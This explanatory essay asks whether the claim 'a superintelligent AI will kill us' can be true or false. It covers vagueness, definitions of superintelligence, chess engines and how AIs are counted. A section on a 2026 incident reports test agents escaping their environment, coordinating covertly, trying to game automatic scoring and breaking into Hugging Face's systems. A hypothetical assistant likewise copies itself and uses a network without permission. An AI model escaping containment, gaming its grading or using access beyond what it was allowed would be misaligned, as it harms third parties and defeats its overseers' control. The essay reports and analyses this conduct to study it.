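# Vague terms in the claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us, and whether the claim can still be true or false

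## The claim and the kinds of unclarity in it

People who predict that "a superintelligent AI will kill us" agree that the technology does not exist yet. They expect companies to build an artificial intelligence (AI) that outthinks humans, and they expect it to develop goals that conflict with ours and to win the conflict. Some critics think this is false, and others think there is too little evidence to say. Still others object that the words of the sentence are too unclear to predict anything. In this report, "the claim" means that sentence and its common variants. Whether the objection about unclarity succeeds depends on which kind of unclarity the claim has and how that kind affects a sentence.

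### A prediction, a conditional and a statement about risk

As it stands, the claim is a flat prediction. Two well-known texts come close to it without quite making it.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence. Its signatories declare that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The Center, a non-profit, announced it on May 30, 2023, with signatures from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) refers to "advanced, future AI systems", but the statement itself refers only to "AI". It does not mention superintelligence or give a date or probability. The release's bolder headline put the risk "on Scale with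 Nuclear War", which compares the size of two dangers. The signatories endorsed a comparison of priorities, and a person could accept one comparison and reject the other.

The other text is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two of the 2023 signatories. Its thesis is that if anybody in the world builds an artificial superintelligence with methods and knowledge even roughly similar to today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky and Soares add that they do not mean this as hyperbole.

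The flat prediction is true only if somebody builds a superintelligent AI and it kills us. The conditional thesis requires only that the first event would lead to the second. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that the flat prediction is false. They write that people can still prevent the creation of a superintelligence, and doing so would not refute their thesis. A harmless superintelligence built by wholly different methods would not refute it either. A Lawfare article on their book also separates the reasons for thinking that a superintelligence is possible from their account of what would follow.

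On the simplest rule in logic textbooks, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so the claim would be true simply because nobody had built a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares plainly mean that building one would cause the deaths, and the subtitle on their publisher's page, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", has "would" where the claim has "will".

A statement about risk commits its signatories to less than a prediction that a superintelligent AI will kill us. A house can be at risk of fire and never burn down, so humanity's survival would not show that the Center's statement was wrong. The statement also contains the word "should", which makes it partly a judgement about what people ought to do.

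The conditional claim and the flat prediction can have different probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence this century, and a 90% chance that it kills everyone if they do. She gives the conditional claim 90% and the flat prediction, for this century, 45% (0.5 × 0.9). If she reports only one of these figures without saying which claim it belongs to, her listeners will misjudge how alarmed she is.

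The little word "a" hides a further choice. "A dog bit the postman" is about one dog; "a dog needs exercise" is about dogs in general. In the same way, "a superintelligent AI will kill us" can mean:

- **some**: at least one superintelligent AI will, sooner or later, kill us;
- **the first**: the first one that anybody builds will kill us;
- **any**: whichever one anybody builds, it would kill us.

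"A superintelligent AI will kill us" could be about some superintelligence, the first one, or any one. If the first runs for ten years without hurting anyone and the second kills everybody, the claim is true for "some" but false for "the first" and "any". If ten harmless ones arrive instead, the "some" reading is still open, because an eleventh might be lethal. The "any" reading makes little sense as a plain prediction, since only one machine can kill all of humanity. It has to be worded as a conditional, that any superintelligence would kill us if it were built, and that may be why the strongest version in print is a conditional.

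Even "any" can be read as allowing exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* contrasts "All people have ten toes", which a single person with eleven toes refutes, with "People have ten toes", which tolerates exceptions. Someone who means the claim in the tolerant way can accept that one superintelligence is harmless and say that he was describing superintelligences in general. An opponent who took him to mean every superintelligence will think that he has changed his claim.

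### Vague, ambiguous, underspecified

In everyday speech "vague" covers most ways in which a sentence can disappoint. The argument about the claim needs finer distinctions.

The *truth-value* of a statement is whether it is true or false. "Paris is in France" is true, and "Paris is in Spain" is false. "Is Paris in France?" has no truth-value, because a question doesn't state anything. The sceptic says the claim has no truth-value either, even though it looks like a statement.

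A term is *vague* if it has borderline cases and no agreed sharp boundary. The stock example is "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, as Varzi observes in *Vagueness* (2003), but we use the word without any exact number of hairs at which baldness begins. A *borderline case* is one that the term neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes, even when all the facts are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a boy who may or may not look obese, whose mother then works out his body mass index. If a measurement settles the question, she only lacked information, whereas a true borderline case would remain unclear after any measurement.

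"Superintelligent" is vague in this sense. If a machine outdid every scientist at research but wrote worse novels than a competent novelist, we could have its complete test results and still not know whether to call it superintelligent. We should expect such cases whenever we apply a word to something new, because nobody has yet needed to decide them. In the encyclopedia entry's example, it is unclear whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. The claim about superintelligent AI concerns a situation at least as unfamiliar.

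A term is *ambiguous* if it has two or more separate meanings, as "bank" does. The best example in the claim is "AI". Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, complains that people in the industry use it sometimes for the language models behind current products, sometimes for chatbots, and sometimes for the machines in *The Terminator*.

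A speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning he had in mind, but vagueness is harder to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a speaker can say that by "child" he meant a young person rather than somebody's offspring, since the word already has both senses. He cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. He can stipulate that boundary for a purpose, but that adds something to the language.

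Ambiguity and vagueness also differ in how they should affect a speaker's confidence. Someone who says that all bachelors are men can remain just as sure after learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal. But someone who says that a ferry is seaworthy should stop being sure on learning that it is a borderline case. Similarly, someone who claims that a superintelligent AI will kill us has no reason to retreat on learning that "AI" also means chatbots, but does have a reason to doubt that the warning covers a particular machine on learning that it is only borderline superintelligent.

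A sentence is *underspecified* if it leaves out something needed to determine whether it is true. "It will rain" lacks a place and a day, and the claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us lacks a date.

A *reading* of a sentence is a way of making it precise that fits the ordinary use of its words. "Tall men need longer beds" has one reading on which tallness starts at 185 centimetres and another on which it starts at 190. One reading of the claim is that a machine better than the best human expert at every intellectual task will cause the death of every human being before 2100. The claim has many other readings, and some could be true while others are false.

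These kinds of unclarity are different from generality. "She owns a pet" doesn't specify the species, but it isn't unclear, since owning either a dog or a parrot would make it true. The claim is likewise general about how the AI would kill us, and any method that did so would make it true. People sometimes call the claim vague because it doesn't specify a method, but they are confusing vagueness with generality. Generality even makes a sentence easier to satisfy, since a more specific one can be false in more ways.

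### The heap

Vague words produce a famous puzzle, the sorites or heap paradox, which writers usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) has it in roughly this form:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
3. The same holds at every further step, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then a million do not.
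4. Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

Each step looks harmless, but the result is absurd. The argument also works in the other direction. The version in Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018) starts with a heap of a million grains and concludes that a single grain is a heap.

"Superintelligent" fits the pattern once somebody picks a scale, such as the number of mental tasks at which a machine beats every human. A pocket calculator is not superintelligent, and one more task never seems to make the difference, so the reasoning concludes that no machine could be superintelligent, however many tasks it masters. The same steps, run backwards from a machine that beats every human at every task, lead to the conclusion that the calculator is superintelligent. Because these conclusions contradict each other, the reasoning cannot establish either one. Philosophers disagree about where it goes wrong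 (some say that there is a sharp boundary which nobody can find, others that the middle cases lack a truth-value), but few conclude that there are no heaps. The lack of a sharp boundary therefore cannot by itself show that "superintelligent" applies to nothing.

### Four complaints

Critics of the claim tend to slide between four complaints, which need different evidence and call for different answers.

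*The sentence is imprecise.* This complaint is about wording, and it is correct. Internet of Bugs also makes it about the book, which describes superintelligence both as smarter than humanity collectively and as better than every human at almost every mental task. A machine could meet the lower of these standards without meeting the higher.

*It cannot be tested.* A vague claim can still be tested. "Tomorrow will be hot in Cairo" is vague, but a temperature of 45 degrees would settle it. Being precise also doesn't make a claim testable, since nobody will ever check whether "exactly 212 sparrows landed on this field on the first of May in the year 900". Internet of Bugs argues that no evidence can touch the predictions of doom, and cites the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who have since moved their expected dates later. But because those forecasters named a year, they made a prediction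 that events could count against, which is why they could revise it. An undated prediction is hard to test because it stays open after every year in which nothing happens.

*Nobody knows whether it is true.* In an endorsement for Yudkowsky and Soares, John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubts that AI development is heading for human extinction, but allows that his doubt may reflect "a failure of imagination". He understands the prediction well enough to think it unlikely and to admit that he might be wrong. This kind of ignorance presupposes that there is a fact we don't know. For example, nobody knows whether the number of trees in Siberia is now odd or even, but, leaving aside borderline trees, it is one or the other.

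By far the strongest complaint is that the claim is neither true nor false, a condition called a *truth-value gap*. The usual candidate is "he is bald", said of a borderline man. More research on his scalp would not settle the question, and answering "false" would be the same mistake as answering "true".

Internet of Bugs covers most of this list in one essay, objecting that the terms are ambiguous, that the predictions are unfalsifiable, and that "smarter than humanity collectively" has no useful meaning. The essay also argues from chaos theory that how humans would react to an attack is inherently unpredictable, so no machine could be certain of defeating them. Even if this argument succeeds, it shows that a particular prediction is false. A critic can consistently call the claim empty on some readings and false on others, but chaos theory couldn't refute a claim that had no content on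 any reading.

### The sceptical argument

The objection from unclarity, set out with its steps visible, is this:

Premise 1: The people who argue about the claim have no agreed meaning for its main terms, "superintelligent", "AI", "kill" and "us".

Premise 2: A sentence whose main terms have no agreed meaning has no content that could be true.

Conclusion: The claim has no content that could be true.

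If this argument works, it also applies to the claim "A superintelligent AI will not kill us", which contains the same terms. A sceptic who accepts the argument's conclusion therefore cannot consistently use that claim to reassure anyone.

"No agreed meaning" can be read in two ways. If it means only that people have agreed on no sharp boundary, the first premise is true, but the second would also imply that "Picasso was bald" has no content. If it means that people share no understanding of the terms at all, the second premise is plausible, but the first needs much more evidence than a list of hard cases. The argument is invalid if the phrase changes meaning between the premises. The sceptic has to show that the claim's terms are less clear than "bald" and "heap", in a way that prevents the claim from being true or false.

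Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a similar argument in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on their book's website. They say that a thing can harm us before anyone has managed to define it precisely, just as a forest fire burns a person whether or not he understands combustion. They use "intelligence" as a label for something observed but not yet well understood. In their view, some real difference explains why humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, whatever the right theory of that difference turns out to be.

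The reply is sound as far as danger goes, because something can happen whether or not anyone has defined the words for it. If machines boiled the oceans, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's own illustration, "kill us" would be true on almost any reading. The reply is weaker as a defence of the sentence, because the sceptic can agree that terrible things might happen and still deny that these particular words predict them. The comparison with fire is also imperfect. People named fire with burning things in front of them, so the word had clear cases long before anyone understood the chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that no machine superintelligence exists yet, and their nearest example is the modern chess program, which they call superhuman in the domain of chess.

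## Whether Deep Blue, AlphaZero and today's models count as superintelligent

Yudkowsky and Soares call modern chess programs superhuman at chess, but they do not call them superintelligences. Other people do, and if they are right, superintelligent machines have existed for years without killing anyone. Whether they are right depends on the definition of superintelligence. Researchers have published several, and the same machine qualifies under some and not others.

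### What the chess machines did

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes the match as more or less the end of high-profile contests between humans and machines. Programs kept improving, and by 2017 the strongest of them, Stockfish, was far better than any human.

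That year DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying human games. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), it overtook the chess program Stockfish after less than 24 hours of training, spread over many processors. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It also became superhuman at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

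AlphaZero's victory showed much greater strength than Deep Blue's. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead should score ten times as much as the opponent. Deep Blue's result implies a lead of about 60 points over Kasparov, but six games are too few to be confident that it was stronger at all. AlphaZero won 64–36, which implies a lead of about 100 points over an opponent that no human could match. Later versions of Stockfish are stronger still. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a rating of 3700, against a human record of 2882, which implies that Stockfish should score about 100 times as much as Magnus Carlsen at his peak.

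### Definitions from Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The oldest definition comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. The word "all" makes his definition very strict. A machine that revolutionised physics but wrote jokes only as well as a good comedian would not qualify.

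*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can. He doesn't consider them intellects, and he notes that they do much worse than a single brain at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A network of computers could qualify.

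Most writers, including Erler and Müller (2025) in *AI as IA*, now quote the definition that Bostrom tentatively proposed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. On this definition, a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom ruled out the chess program Deep Fritz because it is smart only within chess. He accepted terms such as "engineering superintelligence", provided that the speaker states the restriction to a domain.

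In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another of Bostrom's wordings, intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", and reports that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks explains that the wording has to include many domains because computers have long outperformed us in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. It differs from the earlier wording in comparing the machine with the best human minds rather than with "humans", and in requiring only many general domains rather than virtually all domains.

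Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence as better than every human at almost every mental task and also as smarter than humanity collectively. Neither Good nor Bostrom required the second condition.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that writers often use "superintelligence", "ultraintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (an AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can) interchangeably. Their own glossary includes the capacity to improve its own architecture in the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, whereas Good inferred from his definition that such a machine could design better ones. A machine that outdid everyone at everything but couldn't alter itself would therefore meet Good's definition but not theirs.

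### Breadth, margin and comparison class

These definitions differ on whom the machine must outperform, in how many domains, and by how much. None of these criteria has a sharp boundary, but the first, called the comparison class, causes the most trouble.

To say that a machine wins in "virtually all domains", we have to divide mental life into domains and count them. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) depicts an imaginary superintelligence that beats humans in all but three of 20 domains, or 85% of them. Another writer might require 95%. The count also depends on how we divide the domains. A machine that excels at mathematics wins in one domain if we count mathematics as a single domain, but in thirty if we split it into thirty branches. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" doesn't help much, since people are interested in different things.

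Good's and Bostrom's definitions all require a large lead ("far", "much", "greatly"). Elo ratings let us measure a lead in chess, but we have no such scale for wisdom or novels, so whether a machine "greatly exceeds" us there is a matter of judgement. It is also unclear what kind of lead counts. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* reports that Bostrom allows for a machine to outperform us through speed, the combination of many smaller intelligences, or quality of thought. A machine that wrote a novel a minute, each exactly as good as the best novelist's, would greatly exceed her in output while only matching her in quality.

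A machine could outperform an average person, the best expert in each field, or humanity working together, and Bostrom's 2014 definition doesn't specify which, referring only to "humans". The first description by Yudkowsky and Soares looks more exact because it specifies "every human", but "better than every human at almost every mental task" has two very different readings.

In an imaginary world of 100 people and 100 mental tasks, each person is the best at a different task and middling at the other 99. A machine that comes second at every task is better than each person at 99 of the tasks, but there is no task at which it is better than everyone. If the people divide the work so that each does what she is best at, they outperform the machine at every task.

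Good's definition doesn't have this problem, because a machine that beats each person at all tasks also beats everybody at each task. The two readings differ only if "all" is replaced with "almost every", as later writers did to allow for exceptions. The difference matters for the claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us, because a jack of all trades and a machine that surpasses the leading specialist in nearly every field are not equally dangerous.

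"Humanity collectively" is no clearer. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* proposes a chess test in which all the world's grandmasters agree on one move a day against AlphaZero. Nobody has tried this, but its authors would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the humans won one. That seems a good bet, as long as the grandmasters have no computers. If they may consult Stockfish, its 72 draws with AlphaZero in 2017 suggest that they could draw most of the time. In a real conflict humanity would use its tools, including other AI systems, so a machine that could outthink eight billion unaided people might still not outthink them when they have those tools. But people rarely cooperate as well as the imaginary grandmasters, so a machine might face only the fraction of human intelligence that governments and companies manage to bring together in time.

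### Four machines and the definitions

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are harder to classify than chess programs. Those of 2026 write software, translate, solve difficult mathematical problems and answer questions about law and medicine. They surpass specialists at some tasks, but often still need a person to correct them on longer work.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane class generative AI as narrow AI, along with programs for chess or image recognition. This label doesn't distinguish between the range of tasks a system can do and the range at which it is superhuman, which is what definitions of superintelligence are about. AlphaZero is superhuman at the very few things it can do, while a frontier model can do a great many things but is superhuman at only some of them.

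The verdicts below follow from the wording of each definition. Those in the last column also depend on a judgement about how good current models are, so people may reasonably dispute them.

| Definition | Pocket calculator | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | Frontier model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than any human at something | Yes, arithmetic | Just about, chess | Yes, three board games | Yes, some tasks |
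| Good, 1965: far surpasses anyone at all intellectual activities | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 1998: much smarter than the best brains in practically every field | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2014, if "humans" means ordinary people | No | No | No | Borderline |
| Bostrom, 2014, if "humans" means the best experts | No | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: beats each person at almost every task | No | No | No | Arguable |
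| Yudkowsky and Soares: at almost every task, beats everyone | No | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: smarter than humanity collectively | No | No | No, except perhaps at chess | No |

The chess machines don't meet any definition that researchers have proposed for "superintelligence" used without a qualifier. They pass only the test in the first row, which a calculator also passes. As AI Myths points out, anyone who defines superintelligence as simply exceeding human intelligence has to count a calculator as superintelligent, and could argue the same for dogs, which outperform us at catching drug smugglers.

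The frontier models are borderline cases, but only on the more generous readings. On the strict definitions there is much less to argue about.

### Calling AlphaZero superintelligent

Some people call AlphaZero superintelligent. *Is Superintelligence Here Already?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the program reached superintelligent levels in three different games with no human intervention. According to the post, we would all regard a human as superintelligent if they took up chess, Go and shogi and became far better than anyone else within a couple of weeks, so we should regard AlphaZero the same way.

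One forum user replied that mastering three games is more general than mastering one, but that "superintelligence" typically means something far more general still. The user concluded that the two sides disagreed only about definitions.

The argument would be flawed even if its terms were well defined, because skill at games is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. A person who mastered three games in a fortnight would impress us because of what else she could probably do. People play chess with general abilities, such as reasoning and learning, that they can apply to other tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that chess doesn't require those abilities, because a programmer can take shortcuts unrelated to human thought. Early researchers had assumed that a chess-playing machine would need general abilities, but the resulting machine could compete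 with humans only at chess.

That criticism is aimed mainly at programs like Deep Blue, whose methods people wrote by hand. AlphaZero is a better candidate because it taught itself to play three board games. But the same paper argues that developers can also use training to get high scores without producing a program that copes with new tasks. All three games have fixed rules and no hidden information, so AlphaZero's success at them is weak evidence that a system could learn medicine or politics.

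Erler and Müller call Deep Blue and AlphaZero examples of "domain-specific or narrow superintelligence" and add that Deep Blue is even narrower than AlphaZero. They explain that such systems vastly surpass human performance in their domains. AlphaZero does, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only one point. If superintelligence requires a large margin, Deep Blue may not have been superintelligent even at chess.

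Sotos dislikes the phrase "narrow superintelligence", which he considers wordy and a corruption of the meaning that Good and Bostrom gave to "superintelligence". He proposes "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator is a savant, and so is a vastly more complicated program that predicts how proteins fold. "Savant" has the advantage of not suggesting a machine that outwits governments. "Narrow superhuman system" has the same advantage and is plainer. Both terms still leave borderline cases, since a system that came to greatly exceed humans in more and more domains would at some point stop being a savant, and Sotos's definition sets no cutoff.

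### "Deep Blue was superintelligent, and we are alive"

Deep Blue was superintelligent at chess and killed nobody. Whether this refutes the claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us depends on what the person making the claim meant.

If the claim means that any machine that beats humans at something would kill us, Deep Blue refutes it, as would a calculator. Deep Blue also refutes it if the claim means that the first such machine would kill us. AlphaZero is a stronger counterexample than Deep Blue because it probably outplays all of humanity combined. Its harmlessness shows that a machine can be far better than all of us together and still pose no danger, if it is better only at chess.

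If he meant that *some* narrow superhuman system will one day kill us, Deep Blue is no counterexample, just as a harmless mushroom doesn't show that no mushroom is poisonous. Sotos thinks this version deserves the most attention. In his view, the danger from any intelligence depends on what it can act upon. Even a mediocre mind can kill a million people if it runs a police state, while a mind with no connection to the outside world can't harm us. Deep Blue only chose chess moves, but a savant that designed microbes would be more dangerous, particularly in the hands of people who wanted to cause a plague. Sotos argues that such people already exist, and that the savant must come before any superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to include the savant's abilities.

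Sotos supports this with a calculation. If N people can each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the median time until one of them does is roughly 0.69 / (N × P). With 3,000 molecular biologists and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist shortens it by 28 days.

Much depends on that last assumption. Sotos also considers a far more dangerous machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates with 50,000 additional biologists. He replies that we are likely to have that many capable humans sooner than murderous software. But on his own formula, adding this machine to the original 3,000 biologists cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. Superintelligence is therefore unimportant in his calculation only if the machine is not very dangerous or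 a great many humans can already destroy civilisation. He does have a good case that a narrow system could be dangerous even though Deep Blue was harmless.

Most people who make the claim instead mean a machine that outmatches humanity in general, or at least in the skills that decide a conflict, such as planning, persuasion and engineering. Deep Blue had none of those skills, so on this reading the refutation starts from a false premise and does not count against the claim. Refuting this version requires arguing that nobody will build such a machine, or that it would not kill us.

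Someone who claims that a general superintelligence will kill us can't fairly cite AlphaZero as proof that superintelligence has arrived. If AlphaZero's harmlessness is weak evidence about a general superintelligence because AlphaZero only plays board games, then its existence doesn't show that one is close, for the same reason.

### How much superiority would be enough

A machine may not need to be superior in virtually every domain to threaten us, and chess gives a reason to think so. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing. A human beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without progress. Stockfish therefore doesn't understand chess better than all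 humans in all situations, yet it would still beat any of them. One reader objected that the developers could probably fix this weakness but haven't because it so rarely affects the result of a game. That objection supports the post's main point that gaps in ability matter only if an opponent can exploit them.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* compares chess to a struggle for control of the future. An AI might lose to humans at one set of reasoning puzzles, beat them at everything else and still be capable of taking over. The analogy is imperfect, because Stockfish's opponents cannot change the rules of chess, whereas people at war with an AI would look for whatever it does badly. But it shows that a strict definition of superintelligence can make the claim false for the wrong reason. Suppose an AI kills everyone in 2050 but is no better than a good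 comedian at writing jokes. It would not be an ultraintelligent machine by Good's definition, so the prediction would be false.

Some writers on AI risk reserve the phrase "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI so much more intelligent than humanity as a whole that we could not hope to outthink it. They want to distinguish the AI they are warning about from weaker systems that people have begun to call superintelligent, such as a model that is brilliant at some programming tasks but easily gets lost on others. The definition makes the comparison with all of humanity explicit, and it rules out Deep Blue and AlphaZero.

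Critics object that whether an AI overwhelms us depends on our defences as well as on its intelligence. A moderately superhuman system might overwhelm a world with careless computer security and no plan for a takeover attempt, while the same system might fail against a world that had prepared. Defenders of the term accept this dependence and think it useful, because it reminds people that they can reduce the danger either by limiting what they build or by strengthening their defences. The critics prefer to use "superintelligent" to describe the machine and another phrase, such as "takeover-capable", to describe its position in the world.

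The critics' separation also leaves room to ask how much mental ability an AI would need to defeat eight billion people who can fight back. If "superintelligent" instead means "able to defeat humanity", then "a superintelligent AI could kill us" is close to true by definition, and people can agree with it without taking a view on any machine that engineers might build. The open questions are then whether anyone will build such a machine and whether it would use its power to kill.

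## What counts as an AI, and when it counts as the killer

Deep Blue was a single computer, so it was clear that one AI had beaten Kasparov. Frontier models are harder to count. A company trains one model and runs thousands of copies at once, and the copies can write to each other and divide up work. If some of them killed everybody, we could blame one AI, thousands of AIs, or the company. "Kill" is unclear too, since most deaths have several causes and we usually call only one of them the killer.

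### Legal definitions don't tell us how to count

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The OECD's definition is nearly the same. These definitions help us decide whether something is an AI system, but not how many AI systems there are. Similarly, two people can agree on which parts of the sky are cloudy and still count different numbers of clouds. If a million people are talking to the same chatbot, we could call it one AI system with a million users or a million AI systems, and either description fits Article 3.

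Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, treat this as a practical problem for the law. They imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and a cluster of small open-source models, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. It isn't obvious how many AIs broke the law. They also point out that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control, but doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion when the model runs in millions of instances.

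*This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six candidates for what counts as one AI: the weights (the numbers that training produces and every copy shares), one running instance, the collective of instances, the lineage, the character, and the model together with the tools and surroundings it works in.

Even a running instance is hard to define. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which is about where an AI's mind would be if it had one, explains that no single piece of hardware corresponds to one conversation, and that a service can switch models partway through. On the view the paper favours, the individual is one model running on one conversation, so a switch brings in a second individual. On a rival view, proposed by Chalmers, the same individual continues because the second model takes over the first model's context.

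For legal purposes, Arbel and colleagues want to count AIs by their goals. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets blamed whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. Counting this way makes sense for deterrence, but other purposes might need a different method.

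### One attacker or 700

In a real case from July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Some of the agents (running copies of the models, each with its own task and tools) got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate.

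METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they tried to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

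| If one AI is... | ...then the number of AIs that attacked Hugging Face is |
|---|---|
| a set of weights | two |
| a running copy | about 700 |
| a group of copies that coordinate | one, or several overlapping groups |
| a system together with the people and firm that run it | one |

Much of what METR found makes the group look like one agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information that only the others could use. One passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and the second then sent hundreds of assignments to the rest. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, over 90% soon joined.

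Other findings suggest that these were separate agents. They kept distinct names even when they had the same task, and they sometimes ignored each other's requests to wait. Some began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another came up with a risky experiment, watched others try it, and abandoned its own attempt minutes before finishing because it risked failing its task.

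By Arbel and colleagues' test, the agents that sacrificed their own tasks resemble the twins who count as one, and the agent that backed out resembles the Betty who cares only about herself. METR also warns that the AI tools it used to read most of the material may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The group seems to be a borderline case of a single agent.

### When the count changes a prediction

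Whether we count many copies as one AI or as many usually doesn't matter. Hugging Face suffered the same damage whether we say one AI broke in or 700 did. Some predictions, such as whether stopping the leaders would stop the rest, depend on how closely the copies work together, but we can investigate that without agreeing on how many AIs there are.

Counting copies of a model as separate AIs or as one can mislead someone who adds up risks. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking people. If the copies behave independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If they always behave alike, it is 0.1%. A forecaster may assume the first figure when counting 1,000 AIs and the second when counting one, but the risk depends on how similarly the copies behave. Sotos's formula, which multiplies the risk from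 one biologist by the number of biologists, is reasonable for people who make up their own minds, but less so for copies of one model that recruit each other.

How we count AIs also matters on some readings of the claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us. Suppose the first superintelligent model runs in a million copies, and only the last copy to start kills everybody. The first superintelligent AI killed us if each set of weights counts as one AI, but not if each copy does. The agent that stayed out of the attack is a counterexample to the statement that any AI on the message board would join in, but only if each copy is an AI. And if no copy is superintelligent on its own but the group is, a superintelligent AI killed us only if the group counts as an AI.

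### Machines with their own aims, accidents and weapons

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened *but for* a particular act. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist who would otherwise have got home safely, the driver caused the injury. For the claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us, the test is whether we would have survived if the AI hadn't acted as it did.

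An AI is easiest to count as the killer when it acts on its own aims. Suppose it covers the planet with power stations because it needs the energy, and we starve. We would have lived if it hadn't built them, and nobody ordered it to do so. It need not have intended our deaths, because "kill", unlike "murder", applies even to things without intentions, such as avalanches.

For the same reason, an AI can kill by accident. If an AI in charge of a laboratory released a lethal virus by mistake, we could say that it killed us, although we could say the same of the people who put it in charge.

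The killer is harder to identify when a person uses an AI as a weapon. If a man asks an AI to design a plague and then releases the plague, he passes the but-for test, and so does the AI if he couldn't have designed the plague without it. We would normally say that the man killed his victims, just as we would if he had used a rifle. But an AI that understood his plan and improved it looks more like an accomplice than a rifle. Someone who defends the claim with stories about terrorists should therefore say whether a superintelligent AI that obeys its user counts as the killer.

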